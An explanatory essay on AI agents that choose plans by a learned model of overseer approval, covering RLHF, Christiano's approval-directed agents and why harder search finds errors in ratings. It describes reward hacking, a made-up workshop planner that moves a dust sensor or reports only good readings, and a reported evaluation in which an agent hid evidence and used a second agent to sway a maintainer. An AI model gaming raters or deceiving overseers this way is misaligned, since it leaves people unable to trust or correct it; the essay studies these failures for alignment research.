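# Planning against a learned model of the overseer's approval

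## How an agent plans with a learned model of approval

Some AI agents choose what to do by predicting how a person would rate each option and taking the one with the highest predicted rating. The agent should follow the judgement of this person, called the *overseer*, who may have AI help in forming it. *Approval* is the rating the overseer gives, or would give, to an action, a plan or an outcome. No overseer has time to rate everything an agent might do, so the agent relies on an *approval model*, a program that has learned from past ratings to predict new ones.

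People build agents this way because they often can't write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Someone would have to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that satisfies a rough version of that function will often fail to do what people want. Most people can recognise a good scrambled egg, though. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it.

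The agent selects plans for their ability to win approval, but a plan can win approval without being good. How approval and quality diverge depends on how the agent is built.

### From comparisons to scores

An overseer can score each thing the agent does, but researchers more often ask for comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

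A planner needs scores, however, and the usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item i has a hidden strength p(i), a positive number, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

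P(i preferred to j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))]

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate how often one will beat the other.

The approval model is a neural network that outputs r for any clip, answer or plan. Training adjusts the network to make the overseer's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(the item the overseer chose) over all the comparisons, with a tie counting half for each side. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters make some mistakes however different the two items are.

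The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so the constant can't be learned from the data. This doesn't affect the planner's choice, because it only needs to know which plan scores highest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result from earlier work that, given unlimited comparisons, the overseer's choices determine the value of every possible course of events up to that constant. The result assumes that the overseer sees everything that happened and makes choices that follow the formula. Real overseers see only part of what happened and make mistakes that don't average out, and the number of comparisons is always limited.

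### Predicting results and picking a plan

Approval of an outcome is of little use for choosing actions until the agent can tell which actions lead to which outcomes. The agent predicts this with a *world model*, a learned model of what will happen if it takes given actions. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as something that lets an agent try an action, go back to the same starting point and try another, much as a person does when thinking a decision over. An agent acting in the real world can't do this, because it has to carry on from wherever its last action left it. The basic recipe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, is to fit the model to recorded data by minimising the error in its predictions of the next state, then use it to plan.

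For agents built on language models, the states are usually text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that predict the webpage, terminal output or user reply that would result from a candidate action in the current situation. Some of these models also predict the user's preferences and intentions. This is useful for an assistant, but it also means that the agent can predict how its actions will change what a person thinks.

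*Plan search* joins the pieces. The agent generates many candidate plans, runs each through the world model, gives each predicted result to the approval model, and acts on the plan with the best score:

chosen plan = the plan that maximises r(predicted result of the plan)

The language-model agent in *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) works almost exactly like this. A language model proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would see after each, the same language model scores the predictions, and the agent executes the highest-scoring action. The scorer is a general-purpose model not specially trained on an overseer's ratings. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) built a robot planner that uses a Bradley–Terry scorer and samples 256 action sequences at every control step. Paul Christiano uses the term *approval-directed agent* for an agent that takes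 the action it expects its overseer to rate highest.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching over plans by predicted approval can help, at least with ten sensible candidates to choose from. The agent has already caused some harm on a computer, such as posting a confidential file in a public channel, and has to clean up. A language model writes ten recovery plans in plain English, and a small approval model, fitted to 1,130 human comparisons of such plans, picks one. There is no separate world model, so the approval model scores each plan from its description. People then compared the resulting clean-ups with those of the same agent without the search, and the ratings fitted to their choices imply that they would prefer the searched version 67% of the time.

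In the same experiment, two people who rated the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers attributed this to real differences in what people value in a clean-up. An approval model trained on such data predicts a blend of many people's judgements, which may not match any single overseer's.

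### Training without planning

An approval model can be used without a planner. Christiano and colleagues used model-free training, with no world model and no search. They trained a *policy*, a network that turns each observation directly into an action. The policy acted, the approval model scored its behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Predicted approval shapes the policy during training, and the trained policy then acts without generating or scoring plans. The method needed little human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

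Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same idea to chatbots. The RLHF Book describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, which is an approval model under another name. Finally they have the language model write many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for the last step, which is to maximise

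average predicted approval − β × (distance from the reference policy)

The *reference policy* is the language model's behaviour before this step, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, alongside training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

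Planning and model-free training overlap somewhat. Moerland and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead and also learns a policy that it keeps. A chatbot can also do a limited search over plans if its developers have it write several answers and send only the one that the reward model scores highest.

Still, the distinction affects how mistakes turn into behaviour. A flaw in the approval model affects a model-free policy only if the policy encounters it during training and reinforcement makes the resulting behaviour persist. A planner runs a new search at every decision, and one candidate that exploits the flaw can be enough to change what it does. Leike and colleagues note that a planner can also respond to a corrected reward model without more experience in its environment, and that it can predict a disastrous outcome and so avoid causing it. They add that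 these advantages depend on the approval model being accurate about actions the agent has never taken, which is a demanding condition.

### Where approval and value come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: what the developers want, such as a correct program; the rating a busy human gives; and the automatic score that stands in for that human during training. In their programming experiment, the automatic score was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. It correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as well as one human rater correlated with another (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human ratings at only 0.49. A model can therefore predict human ratings almost as well as another person would, and most of the gap between those ratings and correctness will remain.

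A plan can win approval without being good if the approval model mispredicts the overseer. The model gives a high score to a plan the overseer would dislike, typically because nothing like it appeared in the training data. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Search makes such errors more likely to matter because of the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the highest-scoring of many options to be worse than its score suggests.

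A plan can also win approval because the overseer is mistaken, even when the approval model predicts the overseer's rating correctly. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages to where the user never sees them. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, an installation that failed quietly gets a better rating than one that failed visibly. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a course of events as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. They prove that, even with infinitely many comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to the overseer, at least where the same events always produce the same observations.

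Finally, the plan may change the overseer, or the evidence the overseer relies on, before the overseer gives a rating. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. An agent can raise its observed reward by interfering with whatever computes the reward, including the human feedback that trains it, or with the information that goes into it. They cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by influencing users' emotional state to get more "likes". The survey by Wang and colleagues puts "camera-angle hacks" and the rewriting of software tests in a similar category.

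It can be hard to tell a mistaken overseer from an influenced one, and the hidden error messages are a borderline case. A workable test is to ask whether the overseer would approve of the plan if it were described to them before anyone carried it out. If they would, the fault lies in their judgement, and improving that judgement helps. If they would object beforehand but approve afterwards, the plan gained approval by influencing the overseer or the evidence, and collecting the rating earlier or protecting it better helps.

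### An invented example: dust in a workshop

In this made-up example, an agent must reduce the dust in a workshop. An overseer inspects the workshop, relying on a dust sensor, and rates the result from 0 to 10. The approval model predicts that rating. For simplicity, assume the world model predicts results without error, though in practice its errors would be another source of bad plans. The agent's search has produced four candidate plans.

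| Plan | True value | Rating if judged beforehand | Rating after the inspection | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: replace the filter | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B: an odd sequence of fan and door movements, unlike anything in the training data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| C: clean a little and report only the good readings | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D: move the sensor to a clean corner before the inspection | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 |

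The planner picks D, the worst of the four plans, because D has the highest predicted approval. It doesn't need to represent deceit or want to fool anyone to do this. Researchers say an agent *exploits* the approval model when it chooses a plan because of an error that makes the plan's predicted approval higher than the plan deserves, whether or not the agent intends this.

The excess of predicted approval over true value splits into the three gaps:

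predicted − true = (predicted − rating given) + (rating given − rating beforehand) + (rating beforehand − true)

D's excess is 9.5 = 0.5 + 8 + 1, most of it from moving the sensor. B's is 8 = 7 + 0 + 1, mostly from misprediction. C's is 6 = 0 + 0 + 6. The approval model correctly predicts that the overseer won't notice what C's report leaves out, and the overseer wouldn't have noticed it from a description of the plan either. A has no excess.

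Now suppose the developers retrain the approval model to predict how the overseer would rate a description of each plan before it is carried out. D's score falls to 1, and the planner switches to B, which scores 9. The developers show the overseer plans like B and refit the model to the new ratings. B's score falls to 2, and the planner switches to C, which scores 8. The developers then give the overseer an assistant that points out missing readings. The overseer's rating of C drops to 2, the refitted model's score drops with it, and the planner finally replaces the filter.

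The true value of the chosen plan rises from 0 to 1 to 2 to 7 over the three repairs, so the first two achieve little until the third is made. The order of the repairs also matters. If the developers had first corrected the approval model's mispredictions, B would have dropped to 2 and D only from 9.5 to 9, and the planner would have kept moving the sensor. The repair would have looked like a failure from the outside, even though it had removed a real error. The sequence ends at A partly because the list has only four plans. A real search may score thousands, and the next-highest could be another plan like C.

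## Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014 as a safer alternative to an agent that pursues a goal. In his essay, available on the AI alignment website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, a man named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

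In principle, Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. In the easiest case Christiano describes, Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in ordinary English. For each action, Arthur asks this system what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long time because long reflection might change what Hugh cares about, or even convince him that he is living in a simulation.

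### Why rate actions

An agent that pursues outcomes needs someone to define which outcomes are good. Christiano argues that for a powerful agent, this requires an overseer who could in principle evaluate the entire future of the universe. Rating only the next action requires much less of the overseer. A modest overseer can supervise a modest agent, and developers can improve the two together. Developers also commit to less at the start. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, whereas an approval-directed agent responds to an unforeseen situation by doing what its overseer would approve of there, which may include changing its own design.

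Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do sloppy work, but it won't use all its ingenuity to pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano writes that someone would soon notice the problem unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. That exception is too narrow, because in the workshop example the overseer approves of plan C, which reports only the good dust readings, without knowing that it conceals anything.

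Approval direction limits Arthur's performance to what Christiano describes as "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so when playing chess, he would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano answers that the hypothetical Hugh can be far more capable than the real one. The hypothetical Hugh can use powerful computers and many assistants, and spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play the chess program explores. A program that makes billions of small decisions well could be much smarter than Hugh.

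The ceiling is also part of the case for safety. In a second Arbital post, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with similar designs as "act-based" agents. He says they have only as much foresight as their user, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. If people can't understand how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it. The ceiling holds only if Hugh gives low ratings to plans he can't follow, rather than being impressed by them.

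### Testing the argument on the workshop plans

Christiano doesn't set out his safety argument as a list of premises, but it seems to need these four:

1. The overseer rates actions, not outcomes.
2. The rating doesn't depend on what the action does to the overseer.
3. The approval model predicts the rating accurately for every action the agent considers.
4. The actions that the overseer rates highly are good.

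The second premise excludes plan D, moving the dust sensor, which the overseer would rate 1 beforehand and 9 afterwards. Rating actions instead of outcomes isn't enough to exclude the plan, because someone could ask the overseer to rate "move the sensor" a day later, after the clean readings have misled him.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains approval-direction with a comparison he takes from Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, can succeed by editing the formula. Designers can block this by using the current formula to score every plan, including plans to edit it, which then usually score badly. In approval-direction, the overseer as he is now judges plans in place of the formula, and he disapproves of a plan to brainwash him.

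This does not exclude Plan B, the odd sequence of fan and door movements. The overseer would rate it 2 if asked, but the approval model predicts 9, so only the premise about accurate prediction excludes it. Byrnes raises the same difficulty, asking what happens when the overseer and the approval model disagree. The overseer really would rate Plan C 8, so even perfect prediction would not exclude it, and only the last premise does.

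The last three premises correspond to the three gaps between predicted approval and true value described in the previous section, and small failures in them add up. Suppose each gap can be as large as one point in either direction. A bad plan can then score three points above its true value while the best plan scores three points below its own, so the agent may choose a plan up to six points worse than the best one.

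Whether high ratings go to good actions also depends on how the overseer uses the scale. Christiano gives the example of an agent, Arthur, who is about to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. He could also make his ratings reflect the stakes, for example by giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for turning back. Arthur would then turn back, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

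Having the overseer rate actions in itself offers some protection when the actions are small. The wiki user IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, collects sceptical arguments and Christiano's replies. One reply is that Arthur searches over single actions rather than sequences, so it can reach a bad result only through a chain of steps that each win high approval. IssaRice points out that this depends on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as a single one. Plan D could consist of unscrewing the sensor, carrying it across the room and fixing it to another wall. An overseer who considers these steps one at a time might approve all three (perhaps the sensor needs cleaning, and perhaps the corner is out of the way). Small steps protect him only if he can tell where they lead, and MONA, a later form of Christiano's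 idea, has the overseer consider this when rating each step.

### Approval-direction on the inside

Christiano recognised the problem with plans like C from the start. He wrote that Hugh might wrongly rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval "might find those actions and take them". He proposes making Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well. An ordinary Arthur runs a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh's ratings, whereas an internally approval-directed Arthur runs it because Hugh would approve of running it. Christiano argues that such an agent wouldn't try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the reasoning involved.

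This could catch plan C. Suppose Arthur arrives at C by reasoning that leaving out the bad readings will make Hugh rate the clean-up more highly. Hugh would reject that reasoning even though he would accept the report it leads to. But Arthur might instead arrive at C through a habit of writing short reports that begin with the good news, and Hugh may well approve of that habit.

Plan B is harder to catch, because Arthur can choose it without looking for an error. Arthur scores many fan and door sequences, one gets a 9 by mistake, and he picks it. Hugh presumably approves of searching for good plans. He could disapprove of always taking the highest score from an unreliable model, but Arthur would then need some other way to choose. A critic quoted by IssaRice makes this complaint, arguing that until someone writes down the mathematics that replaces taking the maximum, it isn't clear that the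 new procedure would differ much or avoid the same problems.

The remedy also needs its own approval model to predict how Hugh would rate steps of reasoning. Those predictions have to be accurate, and Hugh has to judge reasoning well, so the third and fourth premises are needed again for these steps. Hugh probably has less experience judging a program's intermediate calculations than judging a clean workshop. Christiano accepts that the process has to stop somewhere. A computer copies data between registers because that is the next instruction. It can't first check whether Hugh approves, because checking would also involve copying data.

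The remedy mostly moves the problem from the agent's plans to its motives. This can still be an improvement, because a bad motive is sometimes easier to recognise than a bad plan, provided Hugh can see the motive. In 2014 Christiano doubted that developers could get internal approval-direction by searching through possible agents and testing only their behaviour, since this gives them no control over how the agent works inside. He later withdrew that conclusion, thinking that such a search, or the gradient-based training used for neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents. In the Arbital essay he wrote that the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Alex Turner went further in his later critique of grader-optimizers, questioning whether an agent should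 aim at evaluations at all.

### Learning approval from examples

If developers have no system that can answer questions about Hugh in plain English, Arthur has to learn Hugh's approval from examples. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version. At each time step T, Arthur has a probabilistic model of what it will observe and of approval[T](a), the rating that action a deserves at that step. It takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a) and records what it observes. Hugh can enter a rating for any step and any action, including actions that Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates its model.

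Christiano compares Arthur, the approval-directed agent, with AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions to maximise its total future reward. AIXI could gain by taking control of whoever enters the rewards, because every later reward would then go up. Arthur compares only the ratings that Hugh, its overseer, would give to the actions available at the present step. An action that makes Hugh more generous tomorrow gets no credit for that today, so Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

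The argument works for later ratings, but Hugh may also enter the rating for today's action after the action has had its effect. Christiano notes in passing that Arthur's predictions depend on what it expects itself to do, since its actions affect what Hugh does later. This could matter in the workshop. Suppose Arthur predicts that it will replace the filter. The sensor then stays where it is, and Hugh would rate moving it 1 if asked. Replacing the filter gets a 7, so Arthur replaces it. Now suppose Arthur predicts that it will move the sensor. Hugh will then see clean readings and rate the move 9, so Arthur moves the sensor, and Hugh is deceived even though Arthur made no effort to manipulate him. Each prediction makes itself true, and nothing in the procedure favours the first over the second.

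Asking Hugh before the action is taken solves this. Christiano's follow-up post on Arbital, *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action instead of taking it. The sensor hasn't moved at that point, so it can't mislead him. The description of the plan still could, if Arthur has any influence over its wording.

Christiano acknowledges another weakness of learning from examples. Someone other than Hugh might enter false ratings, and Arthur might act on them as soon as it expected them to appear. In the worst case, this change in Arthur's behaviour gives the intruder the chance to enter them. Christiano thought the approach was promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

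### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, doubted that a learned predictor of human approval would stay accurate where it mattered. According to Christiano's summary in the comments on the Arbital post about act-based agents, Yudkowsky worried that the predictor would learn a general rule to explain people's choices. The rule might be something like "the human approves of actions that maximise expected utility", but with a definition of utility and a way of reasoning about it that differ from the human's. An agent relying on this rule might then do something irreversibly bad, such as killing its users, because the rule scores that action highest.

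Christiano replied that a person would find this prediction comically bad, so the question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain. He thought it pretty easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. In the post itself, he describes the right behaviour as sitting in a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours. An agent anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do, avoid manipulation, and eventually reach the right behaviour.

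Ryan Carey, another commenter, accepted this for actions that resemble what people ordinarily do. But Carey argued that an agent optimising over all possible actions, instead of sampling from human-like ones, may still find extreme cases that nobody foresaw. Carey's argument seems to describe plan B better. Almost any predictor will have learned that Hugh doesn't want to die, but it may have no relevant examples of fans and doors running in a strange order. Christiano's reply gives reason to think the most flagrant errors are less likely, but it doesn't address the obscure ones.

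Christiano's proposals include a partial safeguard. Hugh can approve of the action "consult Hugh", which would let Arthur ask when it is unsure. This fails when Arthur is confident but wrong. If it predicts a rating of 9 for plan B and 7 for asking, it will choose plan B. Christiano therefore suggests that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult him even when Arthur knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask in some of the cases where it wrongly believes it knows. To prevent plan B this way, Hugh would have to give low ratings to any unfamiliar action taken without asking, and the approval model would have to learn which actions count as unfamiliar.

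### What the overseer has to know

Plan C wins because Arthur has all the dust readings and the overseer has only the good ones. Researchers use the term *informed oversight* for the requirement that the overseer know everything the agent knows that is relevant to the rating. Even a brilliant overseer may still give C an 8 if they never hear about the missing readings.

Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital suggests giving the overseer enough time and resources to understand the agent's thoughts, or having him approve only of changes to the agent's thinking that someone can explain to him. In his post on act-based agents, Christiano adds that the overseer needs to be roughly the agent's intellectual peer, though he can take a few days to evaluate a decision the agent makes in seconds. Byrnes is doubtful because an AI's plans may exist only in the terms of its own inscrutable world model, and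 a present-day overseer can't judge a proposal in future nanotechnology if he doesn't know what its words mean.

Christiano proposes bootstrapping as a way to get a sufficiently capable overseer. In the Arbital post on bootstrapping, he argues that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time, and that this agent can then oversee one slightly smarter still, until the available technology sets the limit. In practice, the real Hugh would rate some fraction of Arthur's proposals, and could consult Arthur before doing so. His ratings would train the approval model, and the better model would make Arthur a more useful assistant, so Hugh's next ratings would be better informed.

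In the workshop, such an assistant could tell Hugh about the missing readings. But Arthur also chooses its advice by predicting what Hugh will approve of. If Hugh can't check the advice, a false claim that the report is complete may score as well as the truth. Bootstrapping should therefore work best where Hugh can recognise a good answer once he has it. This probably includes the missing readings, since he can look at the sensor's log once someone mentions it. On harder questions, the assistant's errors could pass into Hugh's ratings and from there into the next version of Arthur.

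Byrnes rejects the algorithms that Christiano later developed for this purpose but thinks the underlying intuition may be worth saving. Byrnes argues that a person who admires an honest friend often won't trick the friend into admiring them back, because they can imagine the friend's disgust as they consider the trick. The person uses a mental model of the friend as a learned overseer to evaluate the plan before carrying it out. The analogy suggests that the second premise can sometimes hold in a capable mind. However, people also deceive friends they admire, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

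### Christiano's remarks in 2026

In 2014 Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones. Developers have since trained many models by reinforcement learning, and he is much less optimistic about the results. When he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, he said that this training teaches models to get as much reward as possible, according to *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Such a model would be closer to AIXI than to Arthur. According to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

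Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The first lecture, *AI alignment* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026), was about what is working in alignment and what isn't. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it gives models an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach them to help people. Field writes that AI systems "are learning to game this grading process".

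Christiano's example comes from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a product user and argued that the request was reasonable. This isn't approval-direction in Christiano's sense, because the maintainer wasn't the agent's overseer and the agent's task wasn't to win a high rating. It resembles plan D because the agent got around a person's judgement by changing what the person saw.

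*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the expert said in the last lecture that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. This would also undermine bootstrapping, because Hugh sees only a sample of Arthur's proposals, and the sample is a fair guide to the rest only if Arthur can't tell which ones Hugh will see.

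## Why harder search finds the errors in a rating

When the developers in the workshop example stopped plan D, the planner chose plan B, which the approval model overrated by 7 points. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the approval model is wrong about it, and choosing by score favours both kinds of plan. Whether a longer search helps depends on which kind gets the highest scores.

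### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the approval model is right on average, so that its possible scores r for any given plan average out to that plan's true value v. Call the truly best plan "best" and the plan with the highest score "pick". Then, on average,

v(pick) ≤ v(best) = r(best) ≤ r(pick)

The chosen plan has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the best plan. Scores are right on average for each plan, so the best plan's average score equals its value, and no plan is worth more than that. If errors sometimes make the wrong plan win, the chosen plan is therefore worth less on average than its score.

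The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The curse weakens only slowly as the options' true values move apart. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that when the true values are one point apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but its value still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. They had originally published 0.22 because of a simulation error.

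The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't mean the decisions are bad. Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be the best anyone can do, but the estimate is too optimistic, and people often report it anyway. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) sampled 55 management papers with decision policies learned from data and found that 53 estimated the policy's benefit in a way open to this bias.

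For a planner, let the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and let the approval model's errors independently do the same. Each score is the sum of two quantities with identical distributions, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error. If the errors have a different spread, the share that is true value is

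variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

The highest score among 10, 100 and 1,000 plans averages about 2.2, 3.5 and 4.6 respectively. The winning plans are therefore worth about 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3. Each is worth only about half its score, but a longer search still finds a better plan.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence and combine it with prior beliefs. In this example that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction can change which plan is chosen when the approval model is less reliable about some plans than others. A plan that scores 4 has an expected value of only 0.8 if its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The planner should prefer a plan that scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, because its expected value is 1.6. To make this correction, the planner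 has to know how unreliable each score is.

### One bad plan in a thousand

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 6 but is truly worth −10. Only about one ordinary plan in 90,000 scores above 6, so we can assume, as an approximation, that an exploit wins whenever the search finds one. For 100 plans, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and the expected true value of the winner is 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 10 = 0.65.

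| Plans searched | True value without exploits | Chance of meeting an exploit | True value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −5.5 |

The planner does best when it searches 25 to 30 plans. By 200, it does worse than it would by picking a plan at random.

Ordinary tests of the approval model would barely detect the exploits. The exploits raise the average size of its errors from 0.80 to 0.81 and lower its accuracy on random pairs of plans from 75% by about 0.15 percentage points. They do harm because a few of the errors are very large and belong to very bad plans. The standard deviation of the errors rises more, from 1 to 1.12, but this doesn't explain the harm. If the errors had that larger spread and still followed a bell curve, the top-rated of 1,000 plans would be worth about 2.2.

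Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. If a defect affects only the top-scoring fraction δ of plans, it can change the expected value of the best of n by at most

(highest possible value − lowest possible value) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

If the approval model badly overrates a fraction δ of plans, the chance that a search over n plans includes at least one of them is small when n is far below 1/δ and becomes substantial as n approaches 1/δ. Testing the model on pools of 100 plans therefore can't show that it is reliable for a search over 10,000.

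As search gets harder, true value can rise and then fall, but it can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but its analysis also allows the other three patterns, according to the summary in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). In the exploit example, true value would recover if the search were vast. Among a million plans, about eleven ordinary ones score above 6, and the highest-scoring plan would have a true value of about 3.4. This recovery happens only because the exploits in the example can't score more than 6, and real exploits can't be relied on to have such a limit.

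Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply similar reasoning to highly capable agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective provably tends to end in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results, much as 25 plans do better than one or 1,000 in the example.

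### Light and heavy tails

Choosing a plan for its extraordinary score in effect assumes that extraordinary plans are more common than extraordinary errors in the rating. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the bell curve.

In RLHF, a penalty on divergence keeps the trained model close to its reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the approval model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high predicted approval while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it. Suppose the trained model's only change is that once in a million times it gives an answer that the approval model overrates by a million points. Its average predicted approval rises by one point. With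 heavy-tailed errors, the reference policy might already produce such answers once in a trillion times, so the change adds only about 0.00001 units of divergence and the penalty hardly discourages it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the same change adds about 500,000 units. If errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's usefulness grow without bound.

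A planner that picks the best of n can't perform the same trick, because it has to come across an extreme plan before it can choose it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the expected score of the best of n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits the predicted approval but doesn't protect the true value. For errors that are independent of a bounded true value, Gui and colleagues work out what happens as the search gets longer:

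- With bell-curve errors, the winner's true value approaches the best possible.
- With errors whose tails fall off exactly exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the best.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the value of a random plan, because an enormous score is then nearly always an enormous error and carries almost no information about the plan.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

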